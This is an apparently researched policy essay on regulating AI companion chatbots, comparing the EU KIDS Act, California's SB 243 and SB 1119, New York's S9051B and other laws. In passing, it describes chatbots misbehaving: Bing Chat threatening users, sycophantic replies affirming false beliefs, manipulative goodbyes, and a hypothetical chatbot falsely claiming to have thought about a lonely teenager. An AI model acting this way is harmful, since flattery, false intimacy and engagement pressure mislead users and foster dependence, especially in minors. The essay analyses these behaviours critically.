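Evidence about the long-term effects of companions can be slow to arrive. Suh and colleagues published their one-year follow-up about two years after the original experiment. By comparison, the number of companion apps roughly quadrupled in about half that time. A ten-year study of children who grow up with companions would be more informative, but its results would come too late to help those children and would probably describe chatbots no longer in use.

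The number of users is another reason not to wait. If one in ten of the roughly 1.05 million weekly ChatGPT users who may have heightened attachment came to serious harm, that would be 105,000 people, although 99.985% of users would be unaffected.

However, the benefits could also reach many people. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users got real comfort from it, that would be 7 million people. A rule that made the product colder for everyone might hurt far more people than it protected, though perhaps less severely. The number of users makes the decision more important, but it isn't a reason to favor either side.

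It helps to ask how sure a lawmaker needs to be before supporting a particular rule. Say that *p* is the probability that companions do cause serious dependence, *B* is the good the rule would do if they do, and *C* is the loss it would cause if they don't. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a ban on manipulative goodbyes would do 10 units of good if the warning is right and 1 unit of harm if it is wrong. A lawmaker should support the ban if the probability that the warning is right is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Suppose also that banning companions altogether would do 20 units of good if the warning is right and 30 units of harm if it is wrong, because many people would lose something they value. The threshold for that ban is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the warning is right should support the first ban and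 oppose the second.

The units are invented, and people will disagree about them. The calculation also leaves out the value of waiting, which is high if a good study is due next year and the rule would be hard to repeal. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by having a rule expire after three years unless they renew it. Still, no single amount of evidence would justify "acting on companions", because a rule that imposes a light burden needs much less evidence than one that imposes a heavy one.

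### What early rules could get wrong

Restricting AI companions would affect some people who have few alternatives, and a sudden restriction could distress them, as Replika's changes distressed its users in 2023. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend* (2025) quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argued that "for most people real human attention is scarce" and that critics should consider what companions could offer the lonely. The trials support him on short-term relief, but less so on effects over a month. His argument is strongest for people who are unlikely to find company any other way, such as someone who is housebound, and weaker for a student who might otherwise have gone to see a neighbour.

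Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, is more worried about bad laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against "moral panic", which usually means public alarm out of proportion to a threat. She argues that lawmakers are copying measures that failed on social media, such as outright bans and age checks for every user, and that these measures cut children off from useful tools. She also opposes legal time limits and what she calls the "addiction" narrative.

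Ambrose still accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules. She wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag", which a parent would switch on once. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage, and they would have to block any age-restricted content for that user. Companies wouldn't need to collect extra personal information. She also recommends better parental controls, more research funding and measures for conversations in which children mention suicide.

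The flag would be a good way to keep children away from sexual content without asking every adult for identification. It would do less about dependence, which can develop through conversations that contain nothing age-restricted. Parental controls could help with dependence, but Pew's survey suggests that some parents don't realise their teenager uses a chatbot. Ambrose also advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat" sycophancy. Sycophancy can't explain every harm, but Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments give lawmakers good reason to ask companies about it.

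Casper and colleagues describe how industries fighting regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels called for more research as a way to delay it. They print three quotations with the subjects removed and invite readers to guess which concern AI and which concern tobacco or the climate. The quotations are strikingly similar, but people would defend a harmless product in much the same words. In 1954 American senators held hearings on whether comic books were turning children into delinquents, a fear that looks badly exaggerated today. These cases show that people can respond too slowly to a real harm or exaggerate a minor one, but they don't show whether AI companions are more like tobacco or comic books.

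### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues are more convincing on why the evidence is missing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search chatbot that sometimes adopted distressed or aggressive personas and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers missed a chance to learn from it.

Companies can have good legal reasons to stay quiet about possible harms. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in court. Similarly, a company that counts its dependent users gives critics and opposing lawyers a number to quote, while a rival that doesn't count them has nothing to disclose. Lawmakers who wait for companies to volunteer this evidence therefore reward the ones that didn't collect it.

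The solution Casper and colleagues propose depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. For AI companions, a ban on romantic role-play with minors would be substantive, while a duty to report how many users show signs of dependence would be a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these help produce the evidence.

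They list 15 measures of this kind, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, reports on how people use a system after its release, and reports of serious incidents. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the EU had enacted requirements for the last two. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have since begun to implement some evidence-gathering measures, but that it is too early to know how useful they will be.

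With a good reporting rule, policymakers could answer some basic questions about AI companions, such as whether users' attachment usually lasts. A regulator could require companies to publish how many users flagged for attachment are still flagged six months later, along with their detectors' error rates. Neither figure would identify anyone, and together they would be more useful than another survey of whether people like their chatbot.

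The proposal has two weaknesses when applied to companions. Casper and colleagues wrote many of their measures for developers of the most advanced systems, so lawmakers would have to extend them to companies that only build apps. Casper and colleagues also don't discuss the loss of privacy from searching people's intimate conversations for signs of dependence, though they do answer the objections that reporting is burdensome and could lead to further regulation. Companies could limit the loss of privacy by analysing a random sample and deleting the results after counting them.

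Policymakers also shouldn't use process rules as an excuse to postpone other measures. They don't need a year of monitoring reports to decide that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to self-harm.

### What the UN panel concluded in July

The assessment that Bengio presented in July came from a 40-member scientific panel he co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that AI companions bring real benefits, but that they also create serious risks: users may become dependent, be manipulated or come to harm in a crisis. It also warns that companies can use intimate conversations to extract personal data, a risk outside the February report's scope. The UN report doesn't recommend a ban, an age limit or any other rule for companions.

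The panel's preliminary report is worded more firmly than the February report, in which Bengio and colleagues called the evidence mixed and found no clear sign that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The panel writes that companions "create" risks and links sycophantic replies to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Some stronger evidence had appeared since February, but the preliminary report is also much shorter and leaves out most of the qualifications. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half.

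Two of the panel's numbers need care. The panel states that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, whereas Pew's figures for emotional support and companionship add up to 14% at most. The panel must be using a broader definition or a different kind of survey. It also reports harmful responses in 9% of interactions but doesn't describe those interactions. The figure appears in a passage on mental health and suicidal thoughts, so it would be wrong to apply it to ordinary conversations.

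The panel describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, though it doesn't always keep to this. In a chapter on information and democracy, it calls for an urgent shift from moderating content to governing the design of whole systems, because design causes more harm than individual outputs do. This approach suits AI companions well, since harm can build up over many replies that each look acceptable.

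As in February, the direct appeal to politicians came from outside the scientific text. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait. He was talking about AI in general, so it would be wrong to report that UN scientists had demanded action on companions. Politico's opening could lead readers to the same mistake.

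The panel plans a separate brief on child safety, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. Many lawmakers will have voted on chatbot bills by then, as Ambrose counted nearly 100 in American states by August 2026.

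## How have lawmakers responded?

Lawmakers have focused on protecting children. By September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and on 17 September the European Commission proposed a law against chatbot features likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Adults mostly get a notice that they are talking to software and, if they mention suicide, a referral to a crisis service. Many of the strictest rules start in 2027, and the European proposal isn't law yet.

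There is no evidence that the International AI Safety Report 2026 prompted lawmakers to act. New York and California already had laws on AI companions when it came out, and members of the European Parliament had already asked for action. The first American laws followed several deaths and the lawsuits over them.

### What European law already covered

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers nearly every kind of AI system and protects adults as well as children. Under the Act, chatbots should tell people that they are not talking to a human (European Commission, 2025). Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, according to *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, an article by the children's rights charity 5Rights.

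That ban, and a similar one on manipulative techniques, apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If someone gradually stops seeing friends, a regulator may never consider the harm significant. In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to make the Act recognise psychological damage from dependency even without physical harm.

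Developers of the most capable models have a further duty. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that products such as ChatGPT come under rules requiring companies to assess and reduce risks to public mental health. Those risks could include emotional dependence, but the duty applies to the model's provider, so it usually wouldn't cover a start-up that builds a companion on another company's model.

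On 22 January 2026, less than two weeks before the International AI Safety Report came out, *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described European lawmakers pressing the Commission to use its existing powers. They cited companion chatbots and questioned weak enforcement of the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. They also asked whether the Commission would propose binding rules on age checks, but they mainly wanted enforcement rather than a new law on companions.

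In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). In May 2026, the EU still had no specific law on companions, according to a research briefing, European Parliament's *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026). Two months later, a report for the European Commission advised against letting children under 13 use companions unsupervised. It also recommended requiring companies to show that their services were safe for minors (MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026)).

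### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September, deals largely with social media. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would restrict children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. A separate provision, Article 14, covers chatbots.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a European proposal that would require companies to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. The same duties would apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots", so a company couldn't avoid them by marketing its product as a homework assistant.

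The wording of Article 14 doesn't forbid companionship. A company could follow it and still offer a chatbot that comforts a boy who has argued with his best friend, and many teenagers would call that chatbot a friend. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the proposal more strongly, saying that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh puts a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves in a grey area, though this seems one of the clearer cases, since the message has little purpose except to keep the child there.

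Article 14 would also bar chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The proposal's stated reason is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Companies could still keep and use information for safety. For example, if a girl mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot with no record of them the next morning might miss an important warning.

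The privacy argument for this limit is stronger than the dependence argument, because memory had little effect on users in the month-long British trial. Chatbots would keep much of what makes them absorbing even if companies switched memory off.

Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. Training on human approval can make a chatbot warm and agreeable even if no one adds a feature for that purpose. A regulator could argue that the resulting replies are "system behaviour", but would then have to decide how much warmth to allow.

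Companies would have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot and keep monitoring it afterwards, but the smallest would be exempt from monitoring. That exemption looks like a mistake. Dependence takes time to develop, so a company is more likely to find it after release than before, and a small company can run a popular companion app.

A company that builds a chatbot into a social network, video platform or game would not be allowed to switch the chatbot on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. This could significantly affect chatbots like Snapchat's.

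Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that all these protections would apply unless the company had established that a user was over 18. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce them.

### Leaving younger children to parental controls

The proposal is stricter about social media than about chatbots. Children under 13 generally couldn't have a social media account, but they could use an AI companion if a parent enabled and controlled their access. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) asks what evidence justifies the difference.

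She draws on a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their child did. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with these tools, and 42% said they had no support.

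Parents can't control chatbot use they don't know about, and according to the survey, children can usually open a chatbot without asking. More parents would find out if companies had to refuse children access until a parent turned it on. But the rule would work only if companies could recognise a 12-year-old who claims to be 18.

The survey is weaker evidence of harm. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out companions, as Galissaire notes. Among companion users, 59% said they spent more time on companions than they would like, while the figure for general-purpose AI was 45%. This is better evidence of lost autonomy than a count of hours would be, but wishing you had spent less time on an app is common and isn't a disorder.

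The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the KIDS Act, and they may change Article 14. The Commission is collecting comments on the act (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). It has also proposed a Digital Fairness Act against unfair commercial practices online. Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, welcomed the proposal on 12 November. Because the Digital Fairness Act is consumer law, it could also help adults, depending on its final wording.

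### California's two laws

California's first law on AI companions, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must disclose that their chatbots are AI and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also report on those procedures to the state's public health department, and these reports could supply some of the evidence that researchers lack. Users injured by a violation can sue.

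SB 243 also required companies that knew a user was a minor to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and to suggest a break every three hours. Few sessions with a companion last that long, so the reminder was unlikely to have much effect.

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more demanding law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. It replaces SB 243's provisions for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before release, including severe psychological harm, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties start on 1 July.

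The default settings for children will switch off lasting memory and push notifications. These settings will also limit time on the app, and only a parent will be able to change them, according to a press release from the California Senate. Companies will be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm content.

California's *SB 1119* keeps the basic protections of SB 243 for adults, including a crisis procedure that covers users of any age. It sets no limits on memory, notifications or time for adults, including those who are lonely.

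Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. In his veto message, he supported the bill's aim but objected that such broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using chatbots at all. Adam's Law mostly avoids that problem by regulating how companies offer chatbots to children, though a company can still exclude them if it decides that compliance is too expensive.

### New York's list of banned features

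New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025. It requires companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but it originally gave minors no extra protection. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A New York law bars chatbots from suggesting to a child that they are real people, have emotions or opinions, or have an actual relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law also covers flattery, sexually explicit material and messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general can sue companies that break it, and penalties could include damages, destroying data and shutting down the chatbot.

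California requires companies to identify risks to children and show how they addressed them, while New York bans specific chatbot behaviors. California's approach should produce more evidence, because companies will have to document risks they might otherwise not have examined. New York's approach protects children sooner and is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but it depends more on lawmakers choosing the right behaviors to ban. The bans on encouraging secrecy and on claiming to be a real person are easy to defend. The ban on flattery has some experimental support, since warmer models affirmed more false beliefs, but it will be much harder to apply.

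### The other states and Congress

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws as they stood on 1 September, before California and New York added their new ones. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027.

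All twelve require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Disclosure is sensible and inexpensive, but it will do little to reduce attachment. Washington's law requires a reminder every three hours, or every hour for minors, according to BBB National Programs' *AI Chatbot Companions*.

Ten of the twelve, all but New York and Rhode Island, also gave minors extra protection. These laws generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards that keep children on the app, and emotional manipulation and dependency (for example, discouraging a child from seeking help from adults). Most apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does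 so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

Connecticut takes the unusual approach of barring a company from offering an AI companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A strict reading would rule out nearly all companions for minors, since a language model can produce almost any text.

Congress has done little by comparison, although senators have introduced several bills. The *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), from Jon Husted and Andy Kim, would protect minors who use companion chatbots. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require safer design, parental settings and independent audits, and would ban advertising targeted at children. Edward Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* would require safe design features in chatbots available to minors, and includes a finding that teenagers rely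 on chatbots for advice and disclose intimate details to them. The Senate referred that bill to the Commerce Committee. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so a federal law could eventually replace some state laws rather than add to them.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, addressed dependence more directly in draft rules published in December 2025. The rules covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. They barred companies from designing these services to replace social contact or induce dependence. Companies also had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene if a user showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor used a service for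 emotional companionship.

These rules were written for companion-like services, but most protected adults too. They come closest to treating dependence itself as the problem. They would also require companies to monitor every user's feelings and to intervene based on detectors that can mistake role-play for real despair.

In June 2026 the United Kingdom's government announced a plan to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots, alongside a ban on social media for under-16s. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT, which they treat as a confidant and not as a romantic partner. A ban on romantic products could still protect some children from sexual content, but it would leave most emotional use of chatbots unchanged.

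### Companion laws that cover ordinary chatbots

| Law | When it applies | Chatbots covered | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | AI systems of nearly every kind | Everyone |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed in September 2026 | Companions and general-purpose chatbots | Under-18s |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Everyone, with extra rules for minors |
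| California SB 1119 | Mostly from July 2027 | The same as SB 243 | Under-18s |
| New York's first law | November 2025 | Chatbots that sustain a humanlike relationship | Everyone |
| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Companion chatbots | Under-18s |

Only the AI Act is fully horizontal, as Bengio prefers, but some companion laws cover more than their names suggest. California defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use even broader wording, covering chatbots that simulate human conversation.

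This definition is better than one that depends on marketing, because many people find company in general-purpose chatbots. But it also makes it uncertain which products are covered. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* criticized the first version of the federal bill for the same reason, since it might have covered Gemini, ChatGPT and even the language-learning app Duolingo. A rule that prohibits specific conduct would mostly avoid this problem.

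### One teenager under two laws

Suppose Maya, who is 15, does her homework with a general-purpose chatbot that remembers past conversations. On Monday night she types that nobody talks to her at school and that she hasn't told her parents. On Tuesday she opens it to revise for a chemistry test, and it greets her with "I kept thinking about what you told me. Did anyone sit with you today?"

Under the KIDS Act as proposed, the company would have to treat Maya as a minor unless it had established that she was over 18. A parent wouldn't have to enable the chatbot for her, because that rule is for children under 13. But by default the chatbot could not use Monday's conversation on Tuesday, so the question about who sat with her should not appear. If she had written on Monday that she wanted to die, a safety exception would let the chatbot take that into account on Tuesday.

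The sentence "I kept thinking about what you told me" raises a separate issue. It is false, since the model did not think about Maya overnight, and it simulates a personal relationship. To establish a breach, a regulator would also have to show that the chatbot's design was likely to create emotional dependency. One such sentence probably wouldn't be enough evidence, but a thousand conversations with lonely teenagers might be if most of them opened the same way.

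Whether Adam's Law applies depends first on whether the product is a companion chatbot. Maya's chatbot probably is one, because it remembers her and can meet some of her social needs. If the company removed memory for everyone, it could therefore argue that the chatbot no longer sustained a relationship and that the law didn't apply.

If Maya uses an app, her phone's operating system will send the company a signal that she is between 13 and 15, based on the age someone entered when setting up the account. If she uses a web browser, the company will need another way to determine her age, or it will have to give every user the protections meant for children. It could also exclude minors, but then she would lose her chemistry help too.

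If she stays, memory will be off by default, as in Europe. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines lasting memory almost as Europe does. But Maya's father could switch memory on to help with her chemistry, without realising that the chatbot would also remember things she hadn't told him. If she were in imminent danger of suicide, the company would have to notify a linked parent or give her a direct way to reach a crisis line.

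Adam's Law and Article 14 would probably both stop Tuesday's greeting, but they wouldn't address Maya's lack of company at lunch. Neither would stop the greeting today, because most of Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027 and Article 14 is not yet law and may still change.

### Objections and replies

Vague wording is the most common complaint. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. In *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, Popular AI (2026) asks when encouragement becomes flattery. For example, if a user shows a chatbot her first poem and it replies "This is lovely", the reply might be kindness, flattery or an honest opinion.

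Some vagueness is unavoidable, because companies could easily work around a list of forbidden sentences. Regulators can also explain a general duty after lawmakers pass it. The EU's Digital Services Act required "appropriate and proportionate" protection for minors from 2024, and the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidance on it in July 2025. That worked, but companies had no guidance for over a year. Emotional dependency will be harder to explain than privacy settings, partly because the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

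Age checks are a more serious problem because they affect people the laws aren't meant to protect. In New York, companies must remove the banned features or confirm that a user is an adult, so adults may have to prove their age to keep using a chatbot as they do now. For some people, that means showing identification to a company that also holds their most private conversations.

Even accurate checks would catch many adults. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's million users are minors, and that software which estimates age from a face is right 95% of the time for minors and adults alike:

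minors correctly flagged = 50,000 × 0.95 = 47,500

adults wrongly flagged = 950,000 × 0.05 = 47,500

Half of the people flagged would be adults, and 2,500 minors would not be flagged. These figures are invented, but adults will make up a large share of those flagged whenever they greatly outnumber minors.

Lawmakers have some good ways to check users' ages while protecting their privacy. In California, a signal from the user's phone gives a company an age range without requiring a document from each user. The state's proposed regulations would also allow cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else. A company could avoid age checks by giving everyone the protections meant for children. Adults would lose little if companions were banned from encouraging secrecy, but they would lose more if the protections removed a memory feature they find useful.

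In the United States, the First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a ban on flattery looks like one. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. States can reply that they are regulating the design of a product, or that a chatbot's output isn't anyone's speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling came early in the case, which later settled. Rules on memory and notifications are probably more likely to survive a court challenge than rules on what a chatbot may say.

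Finally, as Ambrose warns, restrictions could cut children off from something useful. Maya may have told the chatbot about school because she had nobody else to tell. Supporters can reply that Article 14 and Adam's Law still let a chatbot listen to her. They limit how it can later use what she told it, and both allow for emergencies.

That reply is convincing for a child who starts using a chatbot after the rules take effect, but weaker for one who has confided in the same chatbot for two years and finds in July 2027 that it no longer remembers her. Some of these children will probably be distressed, as Replika's users were in 2023. Companies know the date, so they should warn these children well in advance and tell them where to find a person to talk to.
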